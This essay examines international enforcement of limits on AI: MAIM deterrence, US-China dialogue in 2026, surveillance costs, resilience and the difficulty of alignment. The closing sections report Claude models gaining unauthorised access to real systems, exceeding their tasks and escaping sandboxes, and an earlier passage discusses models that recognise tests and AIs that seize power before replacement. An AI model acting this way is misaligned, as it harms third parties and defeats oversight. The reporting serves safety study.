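How quickly a cautious leader loses its lead depends on how its rivals make progress. If American developers worked at half speed and Chinese developers kept their current pace, the average American lead of seven months would last 14 months. It would last longer if Chinese progress depends heavily on copying American models, since there would be less to copy. *America First*, an online essay, therefore raises the possibility that the United States could slow down by itself, since it needs China's agreement only if China would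 otherwise overtake it. Slowing down alone might give alignment researchers a useful year or two, but the United States could not keep it up indefinitely.

Trust is also harder to achieve with more states. If a state is 90% sure that each of five rivals will refrain from building, and their decisions are independent, it is 59% sure that all five will. That is just below the 60% it needs when building alone is worth 8. Roussel and colleagues likewise expect that adding players to their model would leave less room for a pause.

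### Penalties, rewards and a Chinese-American core

Governments could respond by imposing trade penalties on states that stay outside an agreement. If the penalties reduce a lone builder's payoff from 12 to 8, restraint becomes possible even if no state fully trusts another. The penalties could apply to chips, as in several of the draft treaties, or to trade in general.

Trade penalties work best against small countries. When the United States raised tariffs on China in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. More than a year later, American officials were still trying to get shipments back to what they considered appropriate levels, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A country that can retaliate like this may not believe a threat to cut off its trade, because carrying out the threat would also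 hurt the country that made it.

Members can also reward restraint by sharing medical discoveries and other benefits of safe AI with every state that complies. Suppose this raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 10 to 13. A state that could get 12 by building alone would then refrain if it were 75% sure that its rival would too. With the trade penalty as well, it would need to be only 38% sure.

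Goldstein and Salib propose a bolder form of sharing, in which the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. They argue that coming second in a race could mean annihilation if the two countries later went to war. A state with a guaranteed share in the leading laboratory would have less to fear from refraining. In the game, if that share raised the payoff for refraining alone from 0 to 3, a state that could get 8 by building alone would refrain even if it did not trust its rival at all.

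The plan would require the United States to share with China a lead it has spent heavily to build, and each country would have to trust the other not to copy the laboratory's work for a secret project. Sharing safety research would be a smaller step. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that this would benefit both countries, because the next advance in testing could come from China. China has also made developers register and test their models for years, so its government would know how to apply an agreement at home.

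The United States and China might also make an agreement first and press other countries to join later. Each would then need to trust one rival instead of many. They have most of the leading developers, and few other countries could build a frontier model if both refused to supply them. A country with so little chance of success would expect to gain little from building one alone, so a modest penalty might outweigh the gain.

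That pressure would weaken as better algorithms reduced the hardware a dangerous model needs. It also depends on the two countries continuing to cooperate. If they stopped, each could protect its allies from punishment, as Russia protected Syria over chemical weapons.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might also punish a builder even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the AI. If it can, it may be able to dominate them, and if it can't, everyone is in danger. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finishes. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

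They describe a series of increasingly serious actions. A rival would start by spying on the project. It could then sabotage it in secret, for example by bribing an employee to tamper with the training data, or by making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer might not realise it had been attacked. If this failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

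The builder would find it hard to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. In the game, a lone builder therefore can't count on getting 12. If a rival has a 40% chance of wrecking the project and leaving the builder with 2, the expected payoff is 8, the same as with inspections.

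Hendrycks and his colleagues think MAIM is already the default between the great powers, but that governments have to keep it stable. They want each side to tell the other what would provoke an attack and how it would respond. They also want governments to keep data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous training run from an ordinary commercial service. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and see it partly as a way to push states towards verification.

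Sabotage, like an attack under the proposed halt, would not require a vote. But the threat of it deters others only if they believe it. Suppose a state that has fallen behind could raise its payoff from 0 to 4 by destroying its rival's data centre, but the attack might start a war, which would give it a payoff of −20. It should attack only if the chance of war is below one in six. A rival that knows this might build anyway, betting that nobody will attack.

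A state may also not know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and each new model might look like either an ordinary product or a step towards superintelligence. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but attacking too early could start a war over an ordinary product. Hendrycks and his colleagues acknowledge that setting thresholds for action and monitoring rival projects are much less well defined than preparing a cyberattack. They also say that managing AI risk is not primarily a technical challenge, which fits the view that enforcement is harder than alignment.

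Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider deterrence promising but dangerous. They think it could slow the most advanced projects for a while but doubt it could stop AI progress permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and spies, the only remaining threat would be missiles, and a small misunderstanding could then lead to war. Better computer security would make a dangerous model harder to steal, but it could also make deterrence less stable.

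Katzke and Futerman see the same danger as a reason not to race at all. They worry that a nuclear-armed state might expect a limited strike to stay limited, and so be more willing to launch one. In one war game about a race for superintelligence, players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict with the leader.

Some advocates of deterrence would have many states share the power to stop a project. An international organisation would gather most frontier computing in a few monitored sites and could cut off anyone who broke the rules. The chips would also have remote off-switches, which a minority of members, perhaps 30%, could use together. Military attack would remain a last resort for states that had the means.

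This would solve the veto problem, because even a great power with many friends could not block the minority. It would also give smaller states a say in a danger that affects them. But in an organisation of 40 members, any 12 could shut down a rival's computers, including those that ran its banks and hospitals. A higher threshold would make such abuse harder, but would bring back some of the risk that a violator's friends would protect it. The United States and China would have to give others a power over them that neither has ever accepted. Engineers would also have to build switches that no hacker could trigger.

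### What governments agreed to in 2026

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, agreed to hold a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials saw the talks as a way for Washington to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. A government can want talks for that reason without wanting to limit its own AI development.

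The first session of the US-China dialogue on AI took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, after which both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but only because Trump prefers that term for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American announcement as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese one as promising it "in November 2026". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also gives the date as November 2026.

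If an AI system escaped from a Chinese company and attacked American computers, a quick warning through the channel might stop Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. But neither country has agreed to stop or slow anything, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

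On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected America and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. A government that reasons this way expects to gain more from building AI than from mutual restraint.

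Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Its headline also reports that Xi called for cooperation on safety. Xi gives up little by taking this position while China is behind, since rules that slowed everyone would slow the leader most. He may still be sincere, since a state that is behind can also have good reasons to fear an accident in the leader's laboratory.

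The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military actions that use AI. In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement covers military use of AI and doesn't limit what countries build, and Bessent described no way to check compliance.

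It is unclear whether the November session of the AI dialogue took place. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that it was still due, and Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting three days later did not mention it. The leaders may have counted their own conversation as the next exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The companies' signatures may matter more than the countries',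 because some of these firms build the most advanced models, but a company could refuse any test it did not consider "appropriate" without breaking its promise.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He can't impose that deadline on governments. They would have to negotiate and ratify any binding agreement, and Trump had rejected global regulation four days earlier.

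As of 5 December, Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting this year. The issues left unresolved in Shenzhen are mostly about tariffs.

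## Whether enforcement would have to last forever

Dynomight's standard is that nobody builds unsafe AI "anywhere, forever". The United States and China have not yet agreed to limit AI development for even one year. Whether enforcement has to last forever depends on how the yearly risk of failure changes over time.

### Constant and falling risk

If enforcement has a steady 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting 50 years and under a 1% chance of lasting 500. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.1% only extends these periods tenfold, to 500 and 5,000 years.

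A falling risk can behave very differently. Suppose the risk starts at *r* a year and halves every *T* years. All the future risk then adds up to a fixed total, and the chance of never failing is

e^(−*rT* / ln 2)

If *r* is 1% and *T* is five years, that chance is about 93%. The speed of the fall matters a great deal:

| How the yearly risk changes from 1% | No breach in 50 years | No breach in 500 years | No breach ever |
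|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 60% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Falls to a half after 5 years, a third after 10, a quarter after 15, and so on | 89% | 79% | 0% |
| Halves every 50 years | 70% | 49% | 49% |
| Halves every 5 years | 93% | 93% | 93% |

The second row shows that a falling risk isn't always enough for permanent survival. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) points out that the total risk over all time must be finite. But a government would probably welcome a 79% chance of getting through 500 years, even if eventual failure were certain.

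The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same reasoning to everything that could destroy humanity's future. In a passage quoted in *What is existential security?*, he calculates that a steady risk of 1% a century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, humanity would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. Ord thinks this may not require ever more effort, because good institutions keep reducing risk long after people set them up. Thorstad (2022), however, argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that humanity probably does not face a brief dangerous period followed by lasting safety.

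For AI, the risk would rise by default. If the number of relevant actors doubled every two years, each actor's chance of breaking the protocol would have to halve about every 17 months for the total risk to halve every five years. Inspectors are unlikely to keep improving that quickly for decades. The risk is more likely to fall because something else makes unsafe AI less tempting to build, easier to stop or less deadly.

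### A halt that ends

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on frontier AI development, but not a permanent one. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, on their book's website, they answer "No." They expect that researchers will eventually find much cheaper ways to build AI, or that some rogue actor will get around the ban. They guess that keeping humanity at its present level of ability forever would take "draconian control" of what people think and do. They would oppose such a limit even without that control, because they want humanity's descendants to be free to explore the stars.

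Their plan is to hold AI back until biotechnology can make some people much more intelligent, who would then try to solve alignment. *Why would making humans smarter help?* explains that today's researchers can't rely on their own judgement that a solution works. A sufficiently intelligent researcher would be confident only when the solution worked, which matters if nobody gets a second try. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds that humans come "pre-aligned", because they share basic motives and can usually follow each other's reasoning.

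Enhancing human intelligence to help solve alignment would be slow. If it were done by editing embryos, the first enhanced researchers would be about 25 before they could contribute much. A ban with a 1% yearly risk of failure has a 78% chance of lasting 25 years, but at 5% a year the chance is only 28%. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* calls the plan highly indirect and would rather work on alignment itself, then use aligned AI to develop the biotechnology. The commenter also worries that enhanced people could have bad values. That seems a fair concern, although a few brilliant people with bad values would still be easier to understand and outvote than a superintelligence.

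Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to be wary of any permanent halt. If danger comes from living at a certain level of technology, such as one where many people can engineer viruses, then staying at that level forever makes catastrophe certain. Moving on quickly would be safer, provided that later technology is less dangerous. But their paper also considers risks from developing something new, where stopping before the dangerous experiment can help. Superintelligence is mostly this second kind of risk. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* treats such a risk as a single sudden drop in the chance of survival. A halt postpones the drop, so it reduces the risk from AI only if people use the time to make the drop smaller.

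How long enforcement must last depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Suppose resuming development today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and governments want to reduce it to 1%. The risk has to halve a little over four times. If it halves every three years, the halt must last 13 years, and if it halves every ten, 43 years. If the halt had a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it would have an 88% chance of lasting 13 years and a 65% chance of lasting 43.

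A developer that pauses alone also has to finish its safety research before its rivals catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause with both requirements. In one example, the developer would need 35.5 months of safety research even if it paused immediately, but its lead would last only 12 months. An international halt removes that deadline by stopping the rivals too, as long as they comply.

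### What would count as a safe time to stop

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that developers should wait until superintelligence is demonstrably safe and controllable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would lift a halt once people had "justified confidence" that development would not cause catastrophe. It says the halt might last years, decades or centuries, and that researchers don't have even a theoretical roadmap for getting there.

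None of these phrases tells a diplomat when the condition has been met. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment for help and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied country could leave. He then graded possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI, including these:

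| Condition | Does it track the danger? | Can everyone check it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Poorly | Easily | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it arrives |
| No serious AI incidents | Moderately | Easily | Weak models may be safe when stronger ones are not |
| A single international AI project | Moderately | Easily | Governments may never agree to create one |
| Enough progress on safety | Well | Moderately | Experts disagree about how much is enough |

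The condition that best tracks the danger is the hardest to check, and people would have strong reasons to manipulate it. A company that wanted to resume training could aim its research at passing the official test instead of at making AI safe. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could deliberately cause AI incidents.

Governments might leave the decision to a council of experts, but they would still have to choose what to ask it. A council asked only about rogue AI might approve a system that would put half the world out of work, and a government that cared more about jobs would reject its advice. Specific tests are clearer but can mislead. Finke describes a safety trial in which testers worked for a total of 3,000 hours, and no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

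Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Under this plan, a country that wanted to race could refuse every proposal and wait for the halt to expire. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has the opposite problem, since either the United States or China could keep the halt going after AI had become safe. If one unsafe system could kill everyone, ending too early is the worse mistake. But governments may be more willing to sign a treaty with an end date, and even a five-year halt is more useful than failing to agree on a permanent one.

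### A guardian AI

When the halt ends, someone still has to stop careless builders from ignoring the safe method. An aligned AI might do this better than inspectors. But as Dynomight argues, an AI guardian with limited abilities, or one confined to a box, would lose to a rival without those limits. So would a "genie" that only follows orders, because it would have to wait for instructions while its rival acted.

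The guardian would need a lot of power. Dynomight imagines letting it control all weapons systems, monitor all life on Earth, and release viruses on its own authority, so that it could spread a cure faster than an engineered plague spreads. People might keep it safe by learning to read its internal workings or by having a weaker AI supervise it. But if supervision made it slower or less informed, it could lose to an unsupervised rival.

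This last step is too pessimistic if the guardian has far more hardware. A supervised AI that was half as effective per chip as a hidden rival, but had a thousand times as many chips, would probably notice the rival and win most contests. It would have more difficulty where a single attack is enough, such as the release of a virus. Keeping its hardware advantage would also mean stopping others from gathering chips, which is most of what a human oversight body would do.

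A guardian could also have a narrower job. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* distinguishes between controlling the world forever and preventing any other AI from taking control for the foreseeable future, and thinks the second might be much easier. An AI that monitored data centres and could switch off their power would be much less frightening than one with an arsenal of viruses, but it would not protect anyone from a dangerous model running on a few stolen chips.

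Law is another obstacle. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* notes that an AI that does what its owners intend would have to obey the laws that bind them. If breaking into a foreign computer is illegal, a company's defensive AI may not be allowed to stop a hostile AI running on one. A government could permit this, but only within its own borders unless other countries agreed.

The political objection is that nobody should have this much power, however good their intentions. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann compare a single ruling AI to a benevolent dictator. They say that political philosophers spent centuries asking who should rule, and made progress only when they asked whether a single ruler was necessary. If the guardian's owners gave it bad orders, or its builders had made a mistake that nobody noticed, there might be no way to remove it.

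They also argue that anyone who can control the first superhuman AI well enough to make it a good ruler should be able to stop it from ruling. Its builders could instead release many such systems at once, with different owners and aims, so that they would keep each other in check and none could dominate. The plan requires computers that are much harder to hack than today's, and it protects people only if the other systems can stop an unsafe AI before it does irreversible harm.

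### Surviving an unsafe system

If society could survive one unsafe AI, enforcement wouldn't have to be perfect. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines resilience as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Suppose enforcement failed about once a century and any failure at the start would be catastrophic, but better defences halved the chance of a failure being catastrophic every five years. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe would again be about 93%, although breaches would continue forever.

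In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling which AI systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also holds back useful applications. They therefore want governments to put more effort into adapting to AI. Toner makes a similar case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* by imagining that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. AI inspectors face much the same problem, because more people can develop a given AI ability as its cost falls.

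Toner recommends treating the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability as an "adaptation buffer", and using it to prepare. Suppose a company found that its newest model could help a beginner make smallpox. Governments would then know roughly what threat to expect, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile masks, watch for new diseases and prepare to make vaccines quickly. Toner would also delay the release of dangerous models to make the buffer longer.

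In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point to the history of computer security. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers took down major shopping sites. Companies responded by improving their software and paying people to report flaws, rather than by restricting access to computers. Programs that find flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a defence based only on keeping AI scarce could fail all at once if somebody found a much cheaper way to train it.

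*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) extends the idea to rogue AI. It calls resilience "highly tractable" compared with slowing AI down, which is politically contentious, or solving alignment, which is technically uncertain. Part of its plan is to make emergency measures survivable. Stopping a rogue AI might require shutting down parts of the internet or the power grid, and a government could do that sooner if hospitals and food suppliers could work without them.

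Attackers may still have the advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) gives the usual reasons from computer security: defenders have to prevent every attack, repairs are slow, especially in places such as hospitals, and attackers can fail many times with little consequence and need only one flaw that works. The paper also tested AI agents in contests where they attacked each other's computers while keeping their own running. When defenders had to keep their services working, the success rates of attack and defence did not differ by a statistically significant amount. This suggests that attackers don't always win, but a contest on a few machines can't show whether a whole country would patch its hospitals in time.

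Biological attacks may be harder to defend against, because people can't update their bodies the way they update software. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that the defenders would have powerful AI too. If the strongest AI could cover the world in factories by 2030, he says, the second strongest could surely install air filters and disease sensors in buildings. This is a good reply to forecasts in which AI transforms industry but not public health. But he assumes that people would let the second AI do this work and that it would finish before an attack.

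People often fail to adopt defences that already exist. Peterson and colleagues say that most of the techniques for building largely secure computers date from the 1960s and 1970s, but that replacing the existing software would cost too much. Kapoor and Narayanan say the effort on resilience is weak partly because the American government finds it easier to restrict a few companies than to coordinate thousands of hospitals, schools and power suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". Resilience therefore also requires action from a huge number of people, but a hospital that ignores the advice mostly endangers its own patients, while a developer that ignores a ban might endanger everyone.

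Resilience is more promising against people who misuse AI than against a superintelligence. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover, and that she would be pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years. More encouragingly, *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI expecting its developers to replace it might try to seize power early, even with a low chance of success. People might then face AIs they could still defeat, and learn from the experience before stronger ones appeared.

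### The price of permanence

If none of this removes the need for enforcement, inspectors will have to keep watching. At first they could watch a few hundred data centres, but as the hardware for a dangerous model became cheaper, they would have to watch ordinary people. Suppose they eventually monitored 50 million owners of powerful home computers, and an automated system wrongly accused one in 10,000 each year. Police would investigate 5,000 innocent people a year and would probably still miss some of the guilty.

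Peterson and colleagues compare three ways to monitor people. A government can watch everyone, which tends to lead to abuse. Citizens can watch the government in return, which discourages abuse but leaves nobody with much privacy. Or machines can do the watching and reveal information only when they detect something that everyone agreed in advance to treat as a threat. Privacy rules written in calm times may not survive the first disaster, even under the third option, which seems best. The US National Security Agency once tried something like that option with its ThinThread programme, which encrypted data about individuals until a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked those protections.

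Whoever controlled AI chips would also have enormous power. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which supports a halt, says central control of computing creates a major risk of authoritarian rule. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that the apparatus for enforcing a pause could move the world toward totalitarianism. A pause that exempted national security could push AI research from companies into secret military projects. Splitting authority between countries would make power less concentrated, but it would make quick decisions harder.

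Enforcement carries its own risk, which also accumulates over time. Ord counts a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. If a worldwide surveillance system had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow, it would have a 78% chance of avoiding that for 50 years, but only an 8% chance for 500. Such a system might be worth the risk for a decade or two while researchers worked on alignment, but it would be far too dangerous to rely on for centuries.

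Kapoor and Narayanan think governments would find it hard to give up emergency powers over AI, because other technologies with dangerous uses will follow. But governments have sometimes lifted controls on a technology. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software, fearing that criminals would use it, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

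A permanent ban on superintelligence would also mean giving up whatever good it could do. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and aligned superintelligence would raise that to 1,400, then launching it now would give them longer lives on average than never launching it, as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%.

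That result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would be about 33%. Bostrom also counts only people already alive. Anyone who cares about the future generations that extinction would prevent should accept far less risk, and could accept a much longer delay.

In Bostrom's models that allow for waiting, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, except when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress. He thinks a pause would help most after developers had built a system they could study but before they deployed it widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recommends stopping earlier, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Bostrom worries that an international ban could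 become permanent by accident, since each generation of leaders might find a reason to wait a little longer. If every country enforced the ban, nobody would be left to show that the technology had become safe.

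## How hard the technical alignment problem is

Governments that halt AI development until researchers solve alignment have to agree on what counts as a solution. It could be a model that behaves well in tests, a method that works even on systems smarter than their makers, or a proof of safety that others can check. A lasting safety protocol needs a method or a proof, because a test result applies only to the model tested.

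### What would count as a solution

Ruling out rare failures by testing takes a huge number of trials. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*, at least in situations like those in the tests. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak notes that commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Showing that an AI system was equally reliable would take about 48 million tests without a failure, and the developer would have to start again with the next model. General AI also lacks a measure of success as clear as a safe landing, and it can go wrong in as many ways as human intelligence can.

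An alignment method would be more useful to an oversight body, which could require every developer to follow it. The online essay *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) describes two standards for such a method. The strict one requires the method to keep working however intelligent AI becomes. Under the looser one, it only has to work on a system capable enough to reduce the overall danger, for example by improving computer security or doing alignment research. According to the essay, the alignment researcher Jan Leike and others know of no method that meets the strict standard but think meeting the looser one is enough.

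Computers can check proofs, and AI has become very good at writing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. But that theorem can be stated exactly in one line, and nobody has written an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI to do what its developers intend.

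Barak proposes giving AI a long, detailed specification, much like a country's laws. Where the rules were clear, the AI would follow them exactly, and otherwise it would do what an ordinary jury would find reasonable. A proof might cover the clear rules, but it is hard to see how one could cover a jury's common sense. Barak adds that nobody yet knows how to make AI comply this reliably, or how to find contradictions in a specification automatically.

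### A scale from easy to impossible

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has compared the possible difficulty of alignment to projects ranging from building a steam engine to solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* turns his idea into a scale. Each level describes what it would take to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the whole of society:

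| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary training, as long as nobody gives the system plainly bad goals |
| 2 | Training on people's ratings of the system's behaviour |
| 3 | Adding ratings by other AIs, which cover more unusual cases |
| 4 | Using AI to supervise work that people can't judge alone |
| 5 | Having aligned AIs research better ways to supervise |
| 6 | Supervising with tools that detect signs of deception inside the network |
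| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems in secure containment |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI systems generalise from their training |
| 9 | A new kind of AI, because nobody can align deep neural networks |
| 10 | Nothing |

Up to level 3, good behaviour is good evidence of alignment. From level 4, an AI that understands its situation may have learned to show evaluators what they want to see, so it would pass their tests whether or not it was aligned. From level 8, AI improves so suddenly that earlier methods stop working and nobody can safely experiment on it. Soares calls this a "sharp left turn".

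According to the essay, the levels are not evenly spaced, and the jumps from 5 to 6 and from 7 to 8 are especially large. It also suggests that more capable models may need methods from higher up the scale. In 2023 it put both the methods GPT-4 needed and the methods developers were using at level 2 or 3, but said the next version might need level 5. If more capable models do need higher-level methods, researchers have to keep their methods ahead of constantly improving models.

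Nobody knows which level is correct, so researchers also disagree about which work helps. Better ratings make AI safe if level 2 is enough, but if level 6 is correct, they mostly make AI more useful and hide the remaining problem. In the essay's joke, researchers therefore complain that "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities".

### Reasons for optimism and pessimism

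Doing what people ask may be simpler to learn than deceiving them. If so, ordinary training would tend to produce an honest, obedient AI, even where deceit would get higher ratings.

Barak has a different reason for hope. He expects much more capable AI to be largely a scaled-up version of current models, so researchers can develop and test safety methods now. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, is even more optimistic about the technical problem. In the comments on his essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, he says people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment.

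Yudkowsky doubts that lessons from weak systems will carry over to strong ones. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that developers have to train AI where mistakes are harmless and then rely on that training where mistakes are dangerous. He knows of no way to train a safe level of ability through millions of safe trials and then use it to save the world. Some problems may also appear only above a certain level of intelligence, so years of good results from weaker models would give no warning of them. For example, a model can't behave well only during tests until it can tell when it is being tested.

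Models in 2026 often suspect they are being tested. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, since the problem became serious only as models became more capable. But it also supports Barak's, because researchers can now study the problem in models that are probably too weak to cause a global catastrophe. Which argument is right depends mainly on whether every important problem will show up this early.

Barak does not expect AI to become safe without deliberate effort. Aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre about a hundredfold, and he thinks AI developers have much less time. He also doubts that methods that show no sign of working on today's models will work on later ones.

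Estimates of extinction risk from AI don't settle how hard alignment is. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% within a decade, although he considered current models low-risk. One commenter on Casper's essay thinks superintelligence will probably cause human extinction. These are personal judgements, and they combine the chance that alignment research fails with the chance that somebody builds dangerous AI carelessly, so two people could give the same estimate and disagree completely about how hard alignment is.

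### What developers and testers measured in 2026

Over the summer, Anthropic became less confident that its models were aligned, which it attributes to incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026), which covers the models released on 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computer systems. The testers had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records, and the fourth in records that the search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that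 showed signs of internet access, but found no other case as serious.

Four incidents in 481 million records is not a failure rate, because most of the records showed no sign that the model could reach the internet, so it had no chance to attack a real system. Anthropic also relied on one of its own models to find misconduct by the others.

A fifth incident happened at the British government's AI Security Institute, which had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

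The institute then recreated the test in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. But it also often attacked in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So confusion explains only part of its behaviour. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

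Mythos 5.2, a newer version, did much better in a related test. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November assessment rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from the rest of the computer. Mythos 5.2 used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

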